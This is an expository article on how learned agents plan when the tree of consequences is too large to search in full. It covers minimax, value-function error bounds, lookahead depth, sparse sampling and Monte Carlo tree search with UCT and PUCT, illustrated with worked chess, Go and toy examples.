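# How learned agents plan ahead when the tree of consequences is too large to enumerate

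## Why the tree of consequences cannot be enumerated

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out what the available actions would lead to. A chess program plans by trying moves and replies on an internal board and comparing the resulting positions. A robot plans by simulating several paths before driving one. A language-model agent, a program in which a text-generating network operates software or web pages, can plan by drafting several next steps and estimating where each would lead. This is called lookahead. The possible consequences form a tree, with the present situation at the root and a branch for each action. Each branch leads to a new situation with its own branches.

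A computer that could follow every branch to its end could choose its actions by comparing the endings and working backward, with no need for estimates. No computer can do this for chess, Go or an afternoon's work on the web, so designers use approximations in place of the branches it never visits. Learned approximations are nearly as old as the field. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes how Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program tuned its scoring of positions by playing against itself.

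### The parts of a decision

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definitions, and a game of chess seen from White's side can illustrate all of them.

A *state* is a description of the situation that includes everything from the past that helps predict what comes next. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) lists what a state must include in chess: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. A photograph of the board is not a state, because it does not show whether White may still castle. An *action* in chess is a legal move.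 A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action. In chess it can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move that doesn't end the game.

A *policy*, written π, gives a probability for each action in each state. It may be as crude as "pick any legal move at random". The *value function* of a policy gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state if it goes on acting by that policy:

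V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over everything uncertain, r₀ is the reward for the first action from state s, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.99 and one step covers a White move and Black's reply. A checkmate now counts as 1, and a checkmate 40 steps later counts as 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so the agent prefers the quick win. Tasks with no natural end need the discount to keep the sum finite, but it is optional in games that always end.

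The value depends on the policy as well as on the state. The same endgame may be worth nearly +1 to a master and nearly 0 to a beginner who does not know how to win it. The optimal value function, V\*, gives the value of each state under the best possible policy.

Finally, the *model* predicts the next state and the reward for an action. The rules of chess supply most of a model, since they determine exactly how a move changes the board, but they don't determine how Black will reply.

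### Minimax on two plies

Minimax settles that question by assuming that Black will choose whatever is worst for White. In two-player games each player's move is one *ply*, so a White move and Black's reply make a tree two plies deep. The positions where the tree ends are its *leaves*, and each needs a score. Shannon proposed a rough formula, f(P), for scoring a position P. It gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, adjusts slightly for weak pawns and mobility, and subtracts Black's total from White's.

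Shannon's worked example has three White moves with three replies to each. The right-hand column of the table shows his figures, and the nine leaf scores are made up to fit them.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Smallest score |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1, +2, +4 | +1 |
| Second | −7, +9, +10 | −7 |
| Third | −6, 0, +3 | −6 |

Black moves last, so the program first takes the minimum in each row. White then takes the maximum of the three minima, which is +1, and plays the first move. In symbols, White picks the move i that attains

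max over i of ( min over j of f(P_ij) )

where P_ij is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j. The rule that carries scores from the leaves to the root is the *backup*, and it matters a good deal which one a program uses. With these leaf scores the second move has the best average (+4, against about +2.3 for the first), and a backup by averages would choose it and run into the reply that costs seven points.

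Deeper trees alternate between max and min in the order in which the players move. If the tree reaches the end of every game, the leaves need no formula, because the rules determine who has won. Schmid describes the full procedure as one pass from the bottom of the tree to the top. This pass produces optimal play for both sides, so in principle minimax solves chess.

### How fast the tree grows

The *branching factor*, b, is the number of actions available at a typical state, and the *depth*, d, is the number of steps ahead that a search examines. A full tree has about b^d leaves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, gives b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for a whole game of chess and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for a whole game of Go. That makes roughly 10¹²³ sequences of moves for chess and 10³⁶⁰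 for Go.

Shannon had reached a similar number by hand. He assumed about 30 legal moves per position, which gives about a thousand combinations for a White move and Black's reply, and 10¹²⁰ variations for a game of 40 such pairs. He wrote that a machine examining one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures work out to about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

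Faster hardware does not help much either, because the tree grows exponentially with depth. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two plies further ahead in chess and little more than one ply further in Go.

Agents that act by writing text face a far wider tree. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and an action is 20 tokens long, about the length of a search query or a short command, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible actions.

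| Steps ahead | Chess (b = 35) | Go (b = 250) | 20-token text actions (b ≈ 10⁹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 250 | 10⁹⁴ |
| 2 | 1,225 | 62,500 | 10¹⁸⁸ |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 3.9 billion | 10³⁷⁶ |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁵⁶⁴ |

A Go tree takes about 39 plies to become as wide as the text tree is after a single action. Nearly all of the strings in the text tree are gibberish, but no rule lists the sensible ones the way the rules of chess list the legal moves, so a text agent cannot start by listing its options.

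Chess has far fewer positions than sequences of moves, because many sequences lead to the same position, but there are still too many positions to store. Shannon considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position. He estimated the number of positions at roughly 10⁴³, compared with 10¹²⁰ sequences.

### With exact values, one step is enough

An agent that had the optimal value function V\* could act optimally by looking only one step ahead. In each state, it would add each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the state that follows, then take the action with the highest total.

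The reason lies in an equation that V\* satisfies, the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V\*(s) = max over a of E[ r + γ V\*(s′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The value of a state is the best that one action can achieve when optimal play follows it. Now replace V\*(s′) on the right by its own Bellman equation. The result is a two-step lookahead, and since the substitution put equals for equals, it gives the same number and the same best actions. Repeating the substitution gives three steps, or thirty, with the same answer each time. Everything that a deeper search could discover is already in V\*.

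The two-player version works the same way, and for some games people know the exact function. In Nim, where players remove matches from piles, a short calculation on the binary digits of the pile sizes shows whether a position is won or lost. Shannon pointed out that a machine with such a function plays perfectly by looking one move ahead, and that Westinghouse had exhibited one at the New York World's Fair. His exact function for chess has only three values (+1 won, 0 drawn, −1 lost), so it gives a slow win the same value as a quick one. Aamachine using it still could not wander among won positions for ever, because Shannon's state includes the count toward the fifty-move draw, and a position counts as won only while White can still force the win in time.

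Schmid concludes that the size of the lookahead tree doesn't matter when the value function is exact, only when it is approximate. When deeper search helps, it does so because the value estimates at the leaves are wrong.

In an exchange of queens, White's queen captures Black's, and a one-ply search using Shannon's formula scores White nine points ahead. A two-ply search includes Black's recapture, which cancels the advantage. The second ply corrects an error in the formula, which counts pieces but ignores imminent captures. An exact function would have scored the position correctly after one ply. Schmid adds that larger trees give better play in practice, but that nothing guarantees it.

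### Shannon's two strategies

Because scores are imperfect and a program can examine only a limited number of positions, its designer has to decide which moves to search and how far. Shannon distinguished two strategies. A *type A* program examines every move to a fixed depth and then applies minimax. A *type B* program examines selected moves and follows each line until it reaches a position stable enough to score.

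Shannon thought poorly of type A, which examines every line of play to a fixed depth. Looking only three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about 10⁹ positions, which takes more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per position. The search may also stop in the middle of an exchange, where the evaluation formula is meaningless. Human masters examine far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in the case Shannon cites, the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all.

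Type B therefore needs two extra functions. The first, g(P), tests whether a position is stable, for instance whether any piece is attacked by a piece of lower value. The program searches until the position is stable, but always for at least two moves and never for more than, say, ten. The second, h(P, M), rates whether a move M is worth exploring in position P. Checks, captures and attacks on major pieces rate high because they leave the opponent few replies. The program raises its standard as it searches deeper, so it explores fewer moves at each position. Shannon also saw that this filter could reject good moves early, so that the search would never examine them. A move that leaves a piece open to capture looks bad at first sight but is often very strong, because the opponent cannot safely take the piece.

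According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, early programmers favoured type B, despite some risk of missing serious tactics. In the 1970s, type A programs overtook type B once they had enough processing power and efficient enough algorithms. One such algorithm is alpha-beta pruning, which skips only branches that provably cannot change the result. Most chess programs today are closer to type A, with some selectivity added. So for decades exhaustive search beat selection by hand-written rules. This is only weak evidence against selection itself, because selection depends on the quality of h, and Shannon's h was a short list of maxims.

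### Three things to approximate

AlphaGo revived the selective approach with learned functions. One neural network estimates who will win from a position, as Shannon's f was meant to do, and another fills the role of h by giving a probability for each move. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui than Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, had in its match against Garry Kasparov. This comparison somewhat overstates AlphaGo's efficiency, since running its networks takes several orders of magnitude more computation than a traditional scoring formula. Still, no Go program using a traditional formula had reached professional strength, however fast it ran.

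Three parts of the Bellman equation can be approximated. In his lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2021) writes the equation in terms of costs, so the agent minimises where the equation above maximises. Computing the exact value function takes too much time and memory, so he replaces it with an estimate. Where necessary, he also approximates the choice of the best action and the average over outcomes.

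The estimate of future value lets the search stop at a leaf and use a number in place of everything beyond it. The agent then doesn't have to search as far ahead, which reduces the depth d in b^d.

When there are 250 moves, or 10⁹⁴ strings, an agent can consider a handful that a policy rates as likely and ignore the rest, which reduces the branching factor b. Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used, narrows the search gradually by running more simulations on the moves that turn out well.

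When an action's outcome depends on chance, the agent can average over a few sampled outcomes instead of all of them. Bertsekas's formula assumes that the agent knows how the system responds to any given action and chance event, just as a chess program has the rules of chess. A robot pushing a cup across a table has no such rules and must learn from experience where the cup will go.

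## Stopping early and trusting a learned value estimate

An agent that cannot follow every branch to its end can follow all of them for d steps and put a value estimate at each leaf. Let V be the estimate. A path that collects rewards r₀, r₁, …, r_{d−1} and ends in state s_d then gets the score

r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^{d−1} r_{d−1} + γ^d V(s_d)

The agent finds the path with the highest score, takes only its first action, and searches again from the state it reaches. If outcomes depend on chance, it averages over them.

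Suppose γ is 0.9 and d is 3. A path with rewards 0, 0 and 5 and a leaf estimate of 10 scores 4.05 + 7.29 = 11.34. A path with rewards 3, 0 and 0 and the same leaf estimate scores 10.29, so the agent prefers the first path. If the first leaf is really worth 8, that path should score 9.88, and the agent has chosen wrongly. Discounting over three steps reduced the error of 2 at the leaf to about 1.46 at the root.

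Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same procedure in another way. The operation T replaces each state's estimate with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using V in place of V\*. A d-step search applies T to the leaf estimates d − 1 times to get values for the states just below the root, then compares the root's actions by one-step lookahead. So a d-step search with V is the same as a one-step search with the improved estimate T^{d−1}V.

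### Where the estimate comes from

In Monte Carlo learning, an agent learns V from final outcomes. It plays a game to the end, then moves its estimate for each position along the way toward the result. The results are real but noisy, because a blunder on move 60 can change the result assigned to a good position from move 10.

The alternative is *bootstrapping*, in which the agent moves its estimate for a state toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Say a chess program values a position at 0.2 and the next one at 0.5, and goes on to win (+1). If it corrects a tenth of the gap and does not discount, Monte Carlo learning raises the first estimate to 0.28 and bootstrapping raises it to 0.23. Bootstrapping doesn't wait for the end of the game, but it copies any error in the later estimate into the earlier one. TD(λ) blends the two, with pure bootstrapping at λ = 0 and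 pure Monte Carlo at λ = 1.

The best-known early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. It played games against itself and used TD(λ) to train a neural network to estimate the chances of winning. The first version looked one ply ahead, and later versions two or three.

An agent can also search without learning any values. In *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies*, Jung, Wehenkel and colleagues (2012) give each leaf the lowest value its future could have, which is B/(1−γ) if no reward is smaller than B. The largest possible reward gives an upper limit in the same way. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the two limits are 10 apart before any search, 3.5 apart at depth 10 and 1.2 apart at depth 20. A learned estimate that is accurate to within 1 narrows the interval from 10 to 2 before any search, while exhaustive search would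 need about 15 steps to narrow it that far.

### How much a wrong estimate can cost

There is a standard guarantee for lookahead with an imperfect estimate. Suppose V differs from the optimal value V\* by at most ε in every state. Then an agent that uses d-step lookahead at every step loses at most

2γ^d ε / (1 − γ)

compared with optimal play. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Applying T once shrinks the error. The estimate enters each action's total multiplied by γ, so each total is off by at most γε. If several numbers are each off by at most γε, so is the largest of them. After d − 1 applications, the values just below the root are off by at most γ^{d−1} ε.
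2. At the root, the discount applies once more, so each action's total is off by at most γ^d ε. In the worst case the search overrates a bad action by that much and underrates the best action by the same amount. A single decision therefore costs at most 2γ^d ε.
3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, but a mistake t steps from now counts only γ^t as much. The total is 2γ^d ε (1 + γ + γ² + …), and the sum in brackets equals 1/(1−γ).

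*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planning for control, gives the one-step case, 2γε/(1−γ). The general formula follows by putting T^{d−1}V in place of V.

| Depth d | Largest possible loss (γ = 0.9, ε = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 5 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 2.4 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values lie between 0 and 10, so a guarantee of losing at most 18 adds no information. The guarantee becomes informative only at depth 7, where it drops below 10. At γ = 0.99, it doesn't drop below the largest possible loss until depth 69. Many chess and Go programs don't discount at all, and with γ = 1 the formula divides by zero and guarantees nothing.

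Searching deeper also requires much more computation. At γ = 0.9, it takes about seven more steps to halve the possible loss, and with 35 actions per step, they make the full tree 64 billion times larger.

The derivation assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and examines every path to depth d. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) drops both assumptions. Its bound adds one term for errors in the model and another for how far the search falls short of the best path. The factor γ^d does not reduce that shortfall, so a deeper search that misses good paths may gain nothing.

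The assumption about ε is harder to satisfy because it covers every state, including those the agent never saw in training. A network trained on sensible chess games may be accurate on sensible positions but badly wrong after one side has given away its queen. An exhaustive search reaches huge numbers of such positions, and because it takes a maximum over noisy estimates, it tends to favour the overrated ones.

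The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because errors affect a decision only if they change the order of the actions, and ε does not measure whether they do. For example, an estimate that is exactly 1 too high in every state has ε = 1, but adding the same constant to every leaf does not change which action scores highest.

### Using lookahead to improve the estimate

So far V has stayed fixed, but most learned agents keep improving it. The classic method is *policy iteration*, in which the agent alternates between computing the value function of its current policy (evaluation) and adopting the policy that one-step lookahead recommends with those values (improvement). *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach* replaces the one-step lookahead with a d-step one. Efroni and colleagues proved that the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and that each round multiplies the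 largest remaining loss by at most γ^d, compared with γ for ordinary policy iteration. With γ = 0.9 and d = 5, at most 59% of the loss remains after a round, compared with 90%. The agent needs fewer rounds, but each one takes more computation.

Exact evaluation means following the new policy indefinitely from every state. Practical programs follow it for m steps and then add the old estimate, discounted by γ^m. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues showed in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that this shortcut can make the estimates worse. Their proof uses four states, which the table lists with γ = 0.9 and d = 2.

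| State | Available actions | True value | Old estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Go to B (reward 1.9) or to D (reward 1) | 10 | 0 |
| B | Stay or go to C (no reward) | 0 | −10 |
| C | Stay (no reward) | 0 | 0 |
| D | Stay (reward 1 each time) | 10 | 0 |

A two-step search from A gives D a score of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. It gives B the same score, because the agent could continue from B to C, where the estimate is 0, so the agent may choose B. With m = 1, the shortcut then sets the value of A to the reward plus the discounted old estimate for B, which is 1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1. The largest error in the table grows from 10 to 17.1.

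The search had already found that B is worth 0 rather than −10, but the update discarded this value. Backing it up corrects the method, giving A a value of 1.9 and reducing the error to 8.1. In general, one round of the shortcut can multiply the largest error by as much as γ^m + γ^d, which is 1.71 here. The corrected method converges at a rate of γ^d per round, whatever m is.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Efroni and colleagues tested both methods on small grid worlds with γ = 0.97. The shortcut needed up to about ten times as many simulator calls, but without added noise it still converged, and the gap narrowed as m grew. They did not prove that it ever fails to converge. They do cite evidence against it from 1999, when Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver found that their method TDLeaf(λ), which learns from the values the search returns, did better than a version that learns from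 the raw estimates. They also suggest that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, might have gained from the same change, since it did not train on the optimal value its search computed.

All of this assumes a separate entry for every state. A large problem needs a function with far fewer adjustable numbers than states, so correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest such function, a weighted sum of features, and shows that the estimates can diverge if lookahead and m together cover too few steps.

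A two-state example shows why. The first state always leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both are worth 0. The function has a single weight w and estimates their values as w and 2w. Starting from w = 1, the estimates are 1 and 2. With γ = 0.9, one-step bootstrapping gives both states a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. No value of w fits both targets, and the least-squares fit is w = 1.08, so the error grows by 8% every round. With two-step bootstrapping, the target falls to 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, the best fit is w = 0.972, and the error shrinks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy introduced this type of example in the 1990s. Winnicki and colleagues extended it and proved that with enough total steps the error stays bounded, and that the number of steps required grows at most logarithmically with the number of states.

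### Choosing the depth state by state

A search can sometimes reach the same depth with less computation by detecting repeated states. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2020) describes a search that first lists the states within reach and then backs up values through each of them once. On an open grid with four directions, there are about a million ten-step sequences, but they reach only 221 squares. This method works well in mazes but much less well in Go, where the number of reachable positions is itself enormous.

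An agent can also save computation by searching deeply only where it helps. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of n states and a reward at the far end. An agent that starts with a bad policy and uses one-step lookahead corrects one state per round, working back from the reward, so it needs n rounds. Ten-step lookahead corrects ten states per round. But in nearly all states the deeper search finds nothing new, because the reward is still out of range or the policy is already right. With 1,000 states and two actions, using ten-step lookahead everywhere means examining about a million leaves per round. Searching more than one step ahead in only nine well-chosen states achieves the same progress with about 4,000.

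To find those states, the agent needs to know where its estimates are still far from optimal. Rosenberg and colleagues propose two rules. Under TLPI, the designer chooses how much the error must shrink in each round, and the agent searches deeper from states where looking one step ahead did not shrink it enough. Under QLPI, the designer sets a computing budget, and the agent uses its deep searches on the states whose estimates are furthest from optimal.

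Both rules need V\*, which is what the agent is trying to find. A rough substitute is enough, and QLPI only needs it to rank the states approximately right. In a 30-by-30 maze, the researchers merged neighbouring squares into blocks, solved the smaller maze and used its values. Even counting that extra work, QLPI needed about as few simulator calls as the best fixed depth. With the exact V\*, some settings did clearly better.

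They then built a version for Atari video games that used a briefly trained network in place of V\*. With the same training time, it scored higher than every fixed depth from 0 to 3 in two games, Video Pinball and Tutankham, and matched the best fixed depth in Solaris and Berzerk. This is a modest gain over a well-chosen fixed depth, but the designer no longer has to run each depth to find the best one.

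### When a shallow search is enough

A very poor value estimate often doesn't require a very deep search, even though the error bound would suggest that it does. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) found this in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They tested how often one-step lookahead gives optimal play when it uses the value function of an agent that acts at random, which can be a very poor estimate of V\*.

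The researchers built a benchmark called BRIDGE from 155 environments, made up of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. All are deterministic, and some are shortened, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. A program listed every state of each environment, in some cases tens of millions, so the researchers could compute the exact values. In 104 of the 155, one-step lookahead on the values of random play was optimal. Random play scores poorly everywhere, but slightly less poorly after good actions, so its values still rank the actions correctly.

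Where one step is not enough, a few more may be. The *effective horizon* measures how much search an environment requires when random play supplies the leaf values. Consider an agent that tries every sequence of k actions, plays m random continuations from each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. If there are A actions, its cost grows as A^k × m, which equals A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest value of

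k + log_A m

at which the agent has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With four actions, one step of lookahead and 64 random continuations give 1 + 3 = 4, so the sampling costs as much as three more layers of exhaustive search.

The effective horizon is about as long as the whole episode if a single sequence of actions earns the only reward, because random play almost never finds that sequence. It stays short if every correct action earns a point, even when all the points arrive at the end of the episode, because the random continuations run to the end and include those points. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2.

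Laidlaw and colleagues then compared it with the performance of two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO adjusts a policy network directly, while DQN learns a value for each action. Each algorithm had five million steps to find an optimal policy. The table shows the results for PPO.

| One-step lookahead on random play | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

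Among the environments that PPO solved, estimates from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed. The best of the older measures, which ignores all rewards beyond a fixed window, reached 0.69. For DQN the figures were 0.74 and 0.58. In 86% of cases, the effective horizon also correctly predicted whether an algorithm would succeed. The older measures reached at most 75% for PPO, but two of them reached 85% for DQN.

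This is good evidence about how hard an environment is to learn, but only indirect evidence about search depth, since neither PPO nor DQN searches when it acts. The exact calculation on BRIDGE is direct evidence, and Laidlaw and colleagues report that nearly all the environments need only a very small k. But the calculation allows unlimited random continuations, and some environments with k = 1 would need an astronomical number of them. It also requires a complete table of states, so nobody can do it for chess or a full-length Atari game. Finally, it assumes random play, and a better policy for the continuations can shorten the effective horizon by reaching rewards that random play would miss.

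## Choosing which branches to grow by sampling and Monte Carlo tree search

A value estimate shortens the tree but doesn't narrow it. Chance widens it further, because one action can lead to many states. A gust of wind can push a sailing boat to any of thousands of slightly different positions, and an exhaustive search would have to examine them all. A search can instead draw some outcomes at random from a *simulator*, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and one possible next state.

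### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that such a search can come close to optimal play however many states there are. From the current state, their method calls the simulator C times for each of the k available actions. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to depth H, and then works back from the leaves:

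Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V_{h−1} over the C sampled next states)

V_h(s) = max over a of Q_h(s, a)

This is the Bellman equation with a sample average in place of the exact expectation. Kearns and colleagues set the leaf values to 0, but point out that an estimated value function can supply them instead.

With k actions and C samples per action, each state has kC sampled successors, so the bottom layer of a tree of depth H has (kC)^H states. With 5 actions, 10 samples each and depth 6, that is 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. This number doesn't depend on how many states the environment has, for the same reason that a random poll of 1,000 people estimates an average about as well in a country of 300 million as in a city of one million.

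The guarantee requires far more than 10 samples. With γ = 0.9, five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a permitted loss of 1, the theorem prescribes a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples of each action at every state. Nobody could run a search that large, and the proof no longer applies if a designer chooses a smaller depth or fewer samples.

The search can take fewer samples far from the root, because discounting makes errors there matter less. Reducing C by a factor of γ² per level cuts the running time to roughly the square root of the original. The search can also merge repeated states in the same layer. When actions have deterministic outcomes, merging leaves an ordinary tree with k^H leaves.

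No sampling method avoids exponential growth in simulator calls for every problem. Kearns and colleagues consider a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf and none elsewhere. Calls to the simulator give a planner no information about where the reward is until it reaches that leaf, so a planner that can only call the simulator needs on the order of 2^H calls to find it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

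In chess, sparse sampling uses as many samples on a move that loses the queen as on the best move. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) calls it very inefficient in practice for this reason. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) grows its tree one simulation at a time and uses the results so far to choose where the next simulation goes.

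The method dates from 2006. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that generations of game programmers had learned to try every move, because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. MCTS deliberately leaves moves out, and in Go it worked much better than minimax. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search chooses an action at each state by a rule that uses the results so far. It continues until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree.
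2. **Expansion.** It adds that state to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays on from there with a simple policy, such as random moves, until the game ends or a depth limit stops it. This continuation is a *rollout*.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the record of every action it chose inside the tree.

The record for an action holds a visit count N and an average result Q. If three of an action's four simulations were wins, Q is 0.75. A loss in the fifth lowers it to 0.6. In a two-player game, a win for one player counts as a loss at the states where the other player moves.

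As the search continues, it visits the stronger moves more often, including the opponent's strongest replies, so the average it backs up approaches the value of the best move for whoever is choosing. Suppose a player has two moves worth 0.8 and 0.2. With equal visits the average is 0.5, and with 90 visits to the better move and 10 to the other it is 0.74. Until the visits concentrate, one strong reply among many weak ones hardly changes the average, so the search can still favor a move like the one in the minimax example, which had the best average but lost a piece.

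Wu (2026), in *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?*, argues that Monte Carlo tree search is not a separate learning method. Every-visit Monte Carlo control is the Monte Carlo learning described earlier, with the agent keeping averages for actions and adjusting its policy after each episode. In Wu's matching of the four steps to this loop, selection and rollout together are one episode under one policy, which already uses past results in familiar states and is still in its initial form in new ones. Expansion creates a state's record on the first visit, and backup is the ordinary update of an average.

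The match is exact for the version with full rollouts. It is looser for programs that stop at a leaf, because they bootstrap from a network's estimate instead of backing up a final result. Vodopivec, Samothrakis and Šter had traced much of the connection in 2017. Wu's note is expository, reports no experiments, and sets aside what makes MCTS effective, which is that the simulations all start from the current decision and follow a good selection rule.

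### The UCT rule

The selection rule has to divide simulations between actions that have done well and actions that it has hardly tried. Statisticians study this conflict as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), treated every state in the tree as a bandit problem of its own. Their method, UCT, chooses the action with the highest

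Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where N(s) counts visits to the state and N(s, a) counts visits to the action. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the search tries the action and grows slowly while the search tries others. The original bandit rule, UCB1, uses c = √2 for payouts between 0 and 1.

Suppose a search has visited a state 100 times, trying one action 90 times with an average of 0.6 and another 10 times with an average of 0.4. With c = √2, the first action scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and the second scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36. The search tries the second action next, although it has done worse so far.

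Kocsis and Szepesvári give a convergence theorem for problems that end after D steps, with the bonus multiplied by D. After n simulations, the error in the root's expected value is of order (log n)/n. The probability of recommending a wrong action falls to zero as a power of n, but that power may be very small because the bound's exponent contains the factor (Δ/36)², where Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and another. For a gap of 0.1, this factor is about 8 millionths.

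The proof is also delicate because UCB1 assumes that each machine's payouts come from a fixed distribution, but in a tree that distribution shifts as the search changes its choices lower down. In *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2022) judged the original argument incomplete and proved convergence for a variant whose bonus grows as a power of the visit count instead of its logarithm.

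Kocsis and Szepesvári got more encouraging results from experiments than from the bound. They generated artificial two-player games by giving each move a random number, positive for one player and negative for the other, and the sign of the total over the moves played decided the winner. UCT settled on the correct move after about as many leaves as alpha-beta pruning needed, both in trees with two moves per state and depth 20 and in trees with eight moves per state and depth 8. With b moves per state and depth d, that number grew roughly as b^(d/2), the square root of the number of leaves in the full tree. Uniform random sampling levelled off at a substantial error rate.

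### A chain that defeats UCT

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives a small example of how slow convergence can be. At each state of a chain, the agent can stop or continue. In a chain of 20 decisions, stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0. Continuing all 20 times gives 1. Until the search reaches that last reward, stopping earlier looks better.

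*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) repairs an oversight in the original proof. Two of its inequalities are enough to show what happens, and both describe the moment just before the search first finds the reward of 1.

- Each state has had at least twice as many visits as the next state along the chain. Counting back from the end, the state six steps from the start has had at least 2¹³ = 8,192.
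- Continuing looks worse than stopping by at least 1/20, so out of a state's N visits, at most 800 × ln N have gone on to the next state.

For the sixth state to receive 8,192 visits, the fifth must have received at least e^(8,192/800), or about 28,000. The fourth must then have received about 10¹⁵ visits, and the third a number of visits with more than 800 billion digits. By comparison, an exhaustive search of a binary tree of depth 20 examines about a million leaves.

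The example is artificial. Orseau and Munos note that because the chain is deterministic, a search that never revisits a finished ending would soon run out of wrong ones. They restore the difficulty by making the tree infinite, so that there are no endings to rule out. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024), which uses the chain to compare MCTS with another method, cautions that such examples don't mean the other method is better in general, particularly where there is chance or an opponent. The chain does show that although UCT is guaranteed to find the best action eventually, the guarantee puts no useful limit on how long this takes.

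### Adding a policy prior and a value network

UCT starts with no opinion about the actions, so it has to try each of them at least once in every state it expands. In Go, that means some 250 simulations before it can compare the moves in a single position. AlphaGo and its successors used a rule called PUCT instead, which chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

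Here P(s, a) is the *policy prior*, the probability that a policy network gives the action before any search, and N(s) is the total number of visits to the state's actions. An action with a high prior gets a large bonus at first. As its visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on the measured value Q.

The table works through one selection with c = 1.5. The actions have had 15 visits in all, and √15 is about 3.87.

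| Action | Prior | Visits | Value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Second | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The search chooses the second action. If the values stayed the same, it would choose that action seven times in a row before returning to the first. UCT with c = √2 would choose the third action, with a score of 2.33, because it has had only one visit. PUCT does not choose it because the network gives it a probability of only 0.1.

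AlphaGo scored a leaf by averaging a value network's estimate with the result of a fast rollout. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped the rollouts. Each uses a single network that takes a position and returns a prior for every move and a value for the position. The search backs up that value directly. AlphaZero learned both outputs by playing against itself. In competition, it played the move with the most visits.

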